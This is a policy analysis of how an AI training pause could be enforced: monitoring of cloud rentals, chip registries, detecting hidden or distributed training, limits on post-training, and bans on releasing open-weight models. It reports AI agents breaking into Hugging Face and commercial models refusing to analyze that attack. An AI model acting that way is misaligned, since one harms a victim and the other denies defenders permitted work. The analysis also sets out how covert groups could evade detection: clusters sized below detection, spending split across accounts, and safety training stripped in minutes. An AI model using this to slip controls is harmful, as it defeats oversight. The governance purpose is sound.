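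In peer-to-peer rental markets, people with spare machines rent them to strangers through a website. A regulator can treat the website's operator as the provider, since it handles the accounts and payments. If a market consists only of software and takes payment in cryptocurrency, there may be no operator to license. Slow connections between the machines make peer-to-peer markets less useful for large training runs.

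A provider in a country that doesn't take part in the pause can ignore the procedure. Heim and colleagues expect rules in only one country to drive malicious customers abroad, and the growth of computing rental in Southeast Asia shows how quickly an industry can develop to serve them. Other governments would have to put pressure on such countries or limit the chips they receive. Nvidia recently said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard. The technology would reveal where the chips are but not who is renting them.

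Stolen accounts get around identity checks because the account belongs to a real customer with a good record. At the assumed prices, 325 H100s cost between $15,600 and $23,400 a day. A university would soon notice a bill like that, but a company that normally spends a million dollars a day might not. The provider could hold any unusual order until someone at the company confirmed it by telephone, as banks do with unusual transfers.

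False alarms would be a problem even if every provider cooperated. Suppose providers check 10,000 customers, one of whom is breaking the rules. With an error rate of 5%, the checks would flag about 500 innocent customers, and with a rate of 0.1% they would flag about ten. Many innocent customers would be legally training models below the limit, and even a detector that recognized training perfectly would flag them. So investigators need to compare the readings with the customer's declared work and total use, and a provider shouldn't close an account based only on a detector's readings.

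### The privacy of cloud customers

Businesses keep trade secrets and medical records on rented machines, and many would object to a provider that monitors what they do and reports to a government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even if nobody reads the files, detailed measurements of how a customer uses the chips could expose information about the customer's data.

Governments could also misuse the system. Heim and colleagues note that the United States used its foreign intelligence law in 2022 to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. If a central office recorded everyone's use of computing, spies as well as police would want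 its records.

Heim and colleagues reply that the checks can rely mainly on information providers already hold for billing and maintenance. Providers would report only customers they had reason to suspect, and foreign customers' records could go to the customer's own government instead of the US government. In the longer term, a customer might use security features built into chips such as the H100 to prove a particular fact about its work without revealing anything else, though these methods still need development.

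This is a good answer to the fear that providers will read customers' files, but it is less convincing about anonymity, partly because a pause would set much lower limits than Heim and colleagues had in mind. With a reporting level of 7,000 H100-hours, a customer could spend around $14,000 before a report was due, and hardly anybody has an innocent need to rent that much anonymously. But a provider can't add up the usage on smaller accounts unless it knows who owns them, so it would have to identify customers well below that level.

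Sharing less information would reduce the harm. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange data in a way that protects privacy to detect split runs. For example, each provider could keep its customers' names and send the central office only a code and a number of chip-hours for each customer. Each owner would have the same code at every provider, so the office could add up the owner's chip-hours and learn the name only if the total passed the reporting level. This would protect small customers from routine surveillance, although a government that controlled both the office and the providers could still match the codes to names.

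## Finding unregistered chips and networks of small machines

Controls on sales and rentals cover only chips whose location is known. When a pause begins, millions of chips will already be in use, and most of their owners will never have been required to report where the chips are. Governments would have to find those chips, then keep looking for any they had missed.

### Declaring and collecting the chips already sold

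The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it into a monitored facility and submit a register. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected, and countries update it every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until an official certifies its destruction, because somebody might repair it.

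Owners would have to declare their clusters, and the authorities would check the declarations against several years of sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting these records from chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. If the records showed that a company had bought 40 H100s but declared none, inspectors would visit.

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. They would still own the chips, and Scher and colleagues don't consider the move too burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

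Governments could also offer subsidized electricity or buy the chips. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at MIRI's price for new ones, and presumably less second-hand. Buying chips back makes most sense for small owners, whom the authorities might otherwise never find. A buyback won't attract covert actors, but it leaves fewer unregistered chips for them to buy.

An appendix to the draft has a different timetable, in which authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The largest clusters come first because they can train a forbidden model soonest. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s take 1.2 days to reach the strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 take 12 days, 100 take 117 days, and 16 take two years.

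Each deadline therefore falls just before the smallest clusters in its group could finish a forbidden run, but the larger ones could finish well before it. A cluster of 99 H100s needs 118 days for such a run, so it could complete six in the two years before anyone had to find it. The 120-day deadline in the treaty text would prevent nearly all of these runs, if governments could actually find clusters of that size so quickly.

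### What the public count shows

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten reported it in July 2026. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could have hidden. The count doesn't show how many of the chips small actors own, since the unknown owners could include both law-abiding start-ups and smugglers.

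Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, or about three million, although it looked only for large facilities. Most of the companies it named could tell a government where the rest are.

Smuggled chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Barnett points out that such chips may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that investigators normally use.

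Krueger's estimate that governments could control over 99.9% of existing chips looks optimistic given these figures, even allowing for search warrants. Even if he is right, about 20,000 chips would remain outside their control, enough for more than 1,200 groups of 16.

### How size affects detection

When records don't show where chips are, investigators have to look for the buildings that house them. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data center. The table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten, except that the power figure for 100,000 chips is scaled up from theirs.

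| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Industrial cooling on a large site | Heavy industry, if judged by power use alone |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Factories and cryptocurrency mines, if judged by power use alone |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
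| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

Satellite images work well for finding facilities with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility with 10,000 fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, but it stands out because it needs cooling towers, which are found on only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters. The rooftop equipment of a 1,000-chip facility looks like a hospital's. A hundred chips fit into a 12-meter shipping container and need no distinctive cooling equipment.

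An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 supports this. It recognized every data center in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that drew less, though four is too few to give a reliable error rate. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster, the kind of site where many lawful small actors keep their chips.

**Power records** can reveal a data center because it uses almost the same amount of electricity day and night. But smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, so the records can only give inspectors a list of places to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. Power records don't work for finding small clusters, because sixteen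 H100s draw roughly 16 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. An owner can also generate electricity on site, which keeps it out of the utility's records.

**Sales records and informants** remain useful when nothing is visible from outside. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips within a country, and somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16. For these smaller clusters, they give higher ratings to undercover operations, where police pose as chip buyers or sellers, and to monitoring the black market and repair shops. These ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested the methods on this problem. Smaller sites leave fewer documents and employ fewer people who might talk.

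### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define an *enforcement breaking point* as the amount of computing below which a control stops working. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits come down, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

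They put that breaking point at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide. They can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. Their summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest computation a violator needs takes more than about 10,000 chips.

By that standard, governments could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for now, because a violator would need 325,000 H100s to reach it in 90 days. They couldn't enforce the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by searching for buildings, because 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach it in three days. Algorithmic progress would also make the higher limit less safe over time. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, 10,000 chips could do what 325,000 do now after 3.2 years. If it fell tenfold each year, that would happen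 after a year and a half.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 depends on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles and what governments would do after finding a violation.

The breaking point is a better guide to hidden government projects than to private groups. A state can close its airspace to foreign aircraft and withhold electricity records, while a private group in a country that enforces the pause faces police who can get a search warrant. Few small actors could afford 10,000 chips, which would cost more than $300 million. But a covert actor may need only 200, and police won't find those from the air. They would need a sales record, a bank transfer or somebody who knows the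 group.

If governments also track every new chip, they need only one thorough search. After that, the number of hidden chips can only fall as they break down, although each remaining chip becomes more useful as methods improve.

### Training across many small sites

A group could also spread its chips among many places, each too small to need registration, and train one model on all of them. This is a form of *distributed training*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking several data centers and communities training models over the internet. Linking data centers offers little concealment. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, each using enough power to be conspicuous. Training over the internet is the relevant kind for small actors.

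Ordinary internet connections would severely slow training across a network of small machines. Chips in a normal data center share their corrections to the model several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that if a model like DeepSeek-V3 were trained the usual way over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sharing the corrections from one step would take about eight days. The full run of 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

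Newer methods greatly reduce this traffic. In DiLoCo, a 2023 method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine what they have learned. Other methods compress the corrections or send only the most important ones. Developers can also divide a model among several machines, so that no single machine needs enough memory for all of it.

The main drawback of training across many sites is that the copies of the model drift apart between updates, and averaging them loses some of the progress. According to Epoch AI, using eight sites instead of one has roughly the same effect as having two-thirds as much computation. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data center to produce an equally good model.

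Post-training is easier to distribute when it consists mostly of running the model. Machines in many places generate answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

#### The largest public runs

Epoch AI estimated that the largest distributed pretraining runs up to December 2025 took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. One of these runs trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters.

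*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports what it describes as the largest collaborative training run so far. Participants could join and leave freely, and together they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the strict threshold in the MIRI draft. The paper reports that the model performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar scale. But each participant used eight B200s, which the MIRI draft would count as a covered cluster.

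*Agora* (2026) describes a much smaller run that may be more relevant to individuals. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. This took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the threshold for monitoring. A cluster of 19 H100s running at 40% of peak could have done the same work in the same time, and that is only slightly more hardware than MIRI would let one person keep at home.

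Epoch AI estimates that these distributed projects have grown by about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, the distributed projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough hardware. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and once had more computing power than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

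This is reassuring if the aim is to keep small actors behind the frontier, but a pause could set its limit far below the frontier. A network the size of Folding@home could reach twenty times MIRI's strict threshold. However, Folding@home recruited volunteers by advertising, and a volunteer project training a forbidden model would have to do the same, so governments could easily find it and act against whoever distributes the software. A covert actor can't recruit strangers in public, so it would have to buy or borrow its machines.

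Controlling AI chips still makes a large difference, because participants in the public distributed training runs so far either owned expensive AI servers or did a modest amount of computation. Ansari cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all such infrastructure. That would be true if any collection of computers could train a dangerous model.

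Distributed training is a more immediate problem for limits on connection speed. Ansari also reports a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions look increasingly doubtful, because developers can now train large models with a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need.

### The gap in MIRI's cluster definition

In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Robi Rahman describes a gap in the original definition of a covered cluster. A secret distributed run was already illegal under that definition, but a small set of chips on its own didn't have to be registered. If inspectors found such a set, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

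The original definition also measured only speed, although training needs memory as well. Some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could, which makes distributed training more efficient. MIRI has since extended the definition to any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

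*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that keeps every site below the original limit and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second, a speed that many homes have. The simulation starts with the computation all the chips could do and reduces it for each source of inefficiency. It subtracts 2% to 10% because the sites combine their results only occasionally, and about 1% because they compress them. The copies' tendency to drift apart matters most and can leave 15% to 90% of the original value. The simulation also adjusts for each site's limited memory, which makes models too small for the amount of training they receive.

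| Limit to exceed | Where it appears | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column shows how much ordinary training would produce an equally good model. A violator who spent $3.8 billion would waste most of it, and no small actor has that much. A well-funded start-up could afford $31 million, and many groups and some individuals could afford $1.6 million. These costs exclude electricity and staff.

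Rahman also assumes that the group trains for about two years, which he derives from the assumption that a pause would slow algorithmic progress to 50% a year. If progress were 3× a year or more, a shorter run would make more sense. He writes that even a six-month run would pass the limits by a wide margin, but that can't be true of the cheapest setup in the table, which exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP by only 30% after two years. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, the group would need about three times as much hardware, at a cost of roughly $5 million.

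The simulation depends on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies and warns that the results above 10²⁶ FLOP are particularly uncertain. The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP requires much less extrapolation. He was initially too cautious in at least one respect, since the Covenant run compressed its updates about nine times more than he had assumed, with almost no loss of quality.

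#### How much the memory limit helps

In April, MIRI said that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The May report still gives about five times as many sites but puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 50% figure is better to use because it comes with the full calculations.

The memory limit does not raise the cost of exceeding MIRI's own strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The cheapest setup that does so in the simulation already complies with the limit, so the price remains $1.6 million. The limit therefore hinders a start-up with tens of millions of dollars more than a small group with one or two million.

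Having to use more sites is probably a bigger obstacle than the extra money. The group has to rent, equip and maintain every site, and each one adds people who might report the group. If that isn't enough, Barnett suggests that governments could reduce the size of cluster that anyone may keep unmonitored, but notes that this would make it harder and more intrusive to track chips.

### Consumer graphics cards

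Most proposals for a pause focus on specialized AI chips and give little attention to the graphics cards in gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude them. Scher and colleagues go further than most, because their definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes, and they measure a cluster by its speed. Under that definition, 50 to 160 gaming computers in one building would count as a covered cluster. But under the draft, countries would monitor only sales above one H100-equivalent, so somebody could collect that many cards without attracting attention.

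As a rough estimate, the 330 contributors to the *Agora* run would need more than four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at that run's speed per machine. Finishing in 90 days would take about 5,700 machines, and probably more, because larger networks lose efficiency. That is a lot of machines for a secret group to buy and house.

The argument for covering graphics cards gets stronger as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a dangerous model fell by a factor of 100, the same 90-day run would need only 57 machines. Barnett thinks controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card could train such a model. Exempting graphics cards would also give covert actors a reason to buy them instead of AI chips.

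However, tens of millions of people own such cards, and nearly all of them use their computers for games, films or design. A register of these owners would be expensive, and much of it would soon be out of date. It would also make a pause unpopular with people who have nothing to do with AI, and it would achieve very little in the early years.

Requiring shops to report bulk purchases would be a sensible compromise. A shop could sell one or two graphics cards to anybody without paperwork but would have to report an order for 50, and the authorities could treat any large collection of cards as a cluster. This would leave gamers alone while making it harder to assemble thousands of cards. It wouldn't catch a patient group that bought a few at a time, and it would affect animation companies that use many cards.

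The new memory limit needs clearer wording for the same reason. Rahman applies it to high-bandwidth memory, which consumer cards don't have, and says animation companies' computers would fall well below it. The amended treaty text refers to "accelerator memory", which could include ordinary graphics memory. Under the broader reading, a studio with 54 cards of 24 gigabytes each would have to register.

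### Informants, inspections and network monitoring

Rahman compares several ways to catch a secret distributed run. The table gives his ratings for private groups. The ratings are informed guesses, and he mainly has a well-resourced developer in mind.

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Very low |
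| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting internet speeds | High | Extreme |

**Network monitoring** is the weakest of these. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a provider could see only how much data a customer sends and where it goes. A distributed run can work with less than 40 megabits per second at each site, and the average American connection is faster than that, downloading at 310 and uploading at 57. Traffic patterns are also easy to disguise. Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers but expects a competent group might evade detection.

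Slowing everyone's internet connection would work much better. In the simulation, a limit of 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But it would leave American households with about 3% of their current download speed, which no government is likely to accept.

**Inspections** can provide proof that the other methods can't, because an inspector can examine the machines. Evidence at one site may also lead to the rest of the network. Arms control offers a precedent: the United States and Russia carried out 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. But inspectors need a lead, because too many offices and homes could hold 16 chips for them to search at random.

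Rahman adds that investigators should search all suspected sites at the same time, because training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some machines. The national police would usually search private groups' sites, since a treaty inspector has no obvious right to enter a house.

**Whistleblower programs** could begin immediately and would cover chips already in use. The best-known model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending such programs to illegal training.

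This should work well against an operation with hundreds of sites, which needs many technicians, any of whom could report it. The April article says a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, making an informant almost certain. But the later simulation reaches 10²⁶ FLOP with fewer than 5,000 sites, and the cheapest way to exceed MIRI's strict threshold takes only a handful of people. Those people may know and trust one another, and members of an ideological group may not care about money.

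The American formula would also need to change for small actors. A share of the penalty is a large reward when the violator is a bank, but may be worth nothing when it is a bankrupt start-up or a group with no assets. A pause regime would do better to promise a fixed sum from public funds to suppliers, landlords and electricians as well as members of the group.

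## Dealing with released models and published methods

Finding hidden chips limits how large a model a covert group can train, but the group may not need to train one, because it can download a finished model and improve it. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which anyone with enough disk space can copy and keep. Moonshot calls it the largest open-weight model to date and ranks it behind only the best American closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*.

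### Starting from somebody else's model

A small actor can build on a stronger model by post-training it, if its weights are open, or by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Distillation works even when the stronger model's weights are secret.

The table compares these routes with training from scratch. The times are calculated for an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

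| What the group does | Computation | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 years |
| Post-trains an existing model up to the limit in the MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| Distills Kimi K2.5 into a model with 32 billion parameters | 10²¹ FLOP | 2 days |
| Removes a model's safety training | At most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 minutes |

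The distillation row assumes 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each and includes the computation used to write them. DeepSeek used about that many examples in January 2025 to teach small existing models to reason. The last row is based on Knaan Harpaz's *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), which reports that researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour on one chip, for less than $2.50.

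The methods that take the least computation also achieve the least. Removing safety training makes a model more obedient but no more capable, and a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it imitates. Making a strong model stronger takes more computation. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The difference suggests that the post-training took up to 10²⁴ FLOP, though both figures are rounded. DeepSeek's own figure of about 147,000 chip-hours implies roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

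### How far released models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It had measured a lag of three months in October 2025. The gap may be wider for cyberattack skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October.

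The four-month lag understates how far open models are behind, because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the best closed models have improved since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model scored 60. On Epoch AI's index the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A small group would probably need much longer than OpenAI to close a gap of that size.

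Standard tests may also be inaccurate for both kinds of model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that the main comparisons give every model the same simple tools, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate ones.

Even with these uncertainties, a pause would start with very capable models already publicly available. The earlier catch-up estimates were that a group with 16 H100s would need about two to seven years to match Grok 4. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The group could therefore have had roughly the same capability by downloading a file, so the catch-up estimates apply only to capabilities that nobody has released.

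Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴, only four or five times the strict threshold of 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft. Kimi K2.5 took six times the threshold. The threshold would stop anyone from repeating these runs, but the models already exist. With present methods, anyone who trained from scratch within the limit would probably get a weaker model than the ones available for free, so it makes sense for a small actor, lawful or not, to start with a released model.

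### Why running a model is so hard to control

Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. He puts the best open models at about one terabyte. The unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft, sixteen H100s with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, is just large enough to hold one.

Controlling training therefore doesn't help much once a dangerous model has escaped. Even by Krueger's optimistic estimate, about 20,000 chips would stay outside government control. If these were scattered among groups with 16 each, they would be of little use for training a frontier model, but each group could run one.

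The memory limit that MIRI added to catch distributed training might help a little here. Even at four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the limit, so its users would need a registered cluster to hold it entirely in the chips' own memory. But they could compress it further, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory and accept slower answers.

Deleting a dangerous model might not solve the problem either. Developers train a frontier model on many chips at once and save numerous intermediate versions, so normal training creates many copies. A developer could also secretly extract the parameters from its own hardware more easily than a thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even a developer that had destroyed every copy might be unable to prove it. And if governments destroyed today's best closed models, covert groups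 would still have the best open ones.

### A separate limit on post-training

The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training and counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded, but think governments can prevent large modifications. Post-training above 10²² FLOP would need approval, as other training would.

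The limit would affect companies that build products on open models. The coding company Cursor based its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a consultancy's blog post. The post mentions a one-quarter to three-quarters split of the computation, apparently between Moonshot's training and Cursor's own. Even if Cursor did only a quarter, it would have used about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 19 times the limit. The limit would also have stopped DeepSeek from making R1 as it did, if the estimates above are right. So the limit is low enough to block some important improvements.

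The post-training limit is much harder to enforce against a covert group. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to pass the strict training threshold but only six months to pass the post-training limit. Governments would have to lower the cluster limit to 1.6 H100s to make passing the post-training limit take five years too. The post-training limit also applies to each run, so a group could use its whole allowance, save the result and start again. To prevent this, the rules should count all runs on the same model together.

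Smaller changes would remain legal. Removing safety training takes less than a seventy-thousandth of the allowance. The distillation in the table takes a hundredth, which is too little to require reporting. With 10²³ FLOP, a group could train Kimi K2.5 on about 520 billion additional tokens, enough to teach it a great deal about one subject. A post-training limit can slow the growth of general capability, but it can't stop someone from specializing a released model for a harmful purpose.

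### Stopping new releases

Governments could instead forbid developers to publish the parameters of any model above a set level of capability, which would keep the free models that others can build on from improving. The ban would matter most at the beginning of a pause, when companies would hold finished models they had not yet published. It should take effect on the day governments announce it, because a delay would encourage developers to publish while they still could.

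Someone would have to test each model before release, and the test should cover what a user could turn the model into. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as published. An examiner should therefore remove the safety training, post-train the model up to the legal limit and test the result. The permitted level also needs a margin for better methods, since a released model can't be recalled and people will be able to apply later discoveries to it.

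The ban would be easy to enforce against companies and most volunteer projects, because they publish under their own names on a few websites. These websites can also remove a model after release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal would hardly affect a determined group that already had a copy. Willison (2026) found seven companies offering Kimi K3 on one marketplace on July 27, and each presumably had its own copy.

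Political support for such a ban is weak. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI at a 2026 conference in Shanghai. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a ban without China would accomplish little.

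Supporters of open models also have a good recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyze the attack, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Attackers also benefit from open models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

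A release ban would leave GLM-5.2 available to both sides but take away future open models, whose benefits are harder to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, finds few specific studies of their economic effect. A pause would make this loss smaller because developers would be training fewer powerful models. The ban therefore seems worthwhile as part of a pause, though it might do more harm than good without one.

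### Protecting the models that remain closed

A release ban fails if someone steals the parameters, because, as Knaan Harpaz points out, a leaked model is equivalent to an open one. He says that no one had stolen a frontier model as of 2026. But he cites a study by the research institute RAND, which concluded that no AI company was close to being able to keep out the most capable state attackers. A small group is less capable than those attackers, though it might recruit an employee or buy a copy from whoever stole the model.

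Sending one terabyte would take about 39 hours over an average American home connection, and much less time from a data center. A pause would make theft more tempting, because a stolen model would stay near the frontier for years instead of months.

Companies could limit how much data leaves the machines that hold a model's parameters, since users receive mostly text, which takes up very little space. If the only outgoing connection from a secure store carried 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy a terabyte. Such a limit would be difficult for a company that serves millions of users from many data centers, but feasible for models that it keeps only for research. If someone shares stolen parameters with only a few people, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the parameters from spreading further. They would still have great difficulty verifying that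 nobody had made another copy.

#### Copying through outputs

Secure storage doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's outputs, which the company sells. Knaan Harpaz mentions an allegation that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's safeguards to copy its models' reasoning. Companies can forbid distillation in their terms of service, hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, limit how much each customer can buy, and look for accounts that send unusually varied questions.

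The spending involved is small enough to hide. The example in the table needs 4 billion tokens of output, which would cost $60,000 at the $15 per million tokens that Willison lists for Kimi K3. Spread over 100 accounts, that is $600 each, which looks like the bill of an ordinary small business. To spot this, companies would have to share information about accounts, as computing providers would to detect split training runs.

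These limits can protect only what closed models do better than open ones. A group can generate outputs from an open model such as Kimi K3 on its own or rented machines, so it would have no reason to distill a closed model for any skill the open one already has. But for the most dangerous skills, open models' lag of four to seven months could become permanent during a pause, so closed models would still be worth protecting.

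### Monitoring what people do with models

If a dangerous model were released or leaked, governments would have to monitor how people use it. According to Barnett, inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. He thinks this would also require moving small clusters into monitored facilities, and that containing dangerous capabilities might then be prohibitively difficult.

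Companies can realistically monitor people who use a model through their websites or rent their chips to run it. Scher and colleagues note that many AI companies already check for users trying to make biological weapons, though it is unclear how comprehensive those checks are. Large open models are awkward to install, so many users will rent access to them anyway, and the companies that host them could do the same checks.

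No company sees what a group does with a model on its own machines, and machines that can run such models may become very common. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. Much of this progress came from companies training and releasing better small models, so a pause with a release ban should slow it. Without a pause and a release ban, a government that relied on monitoring might have about a year before it had to monitor gaming computers too.

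### Restricting research and publication

A group that starts with a released model still needs methods for improving it, and most of these are free. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, code and training software, but not its training data. Published methods save such a group many experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that experiments and other development work used most of the research computing at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI.

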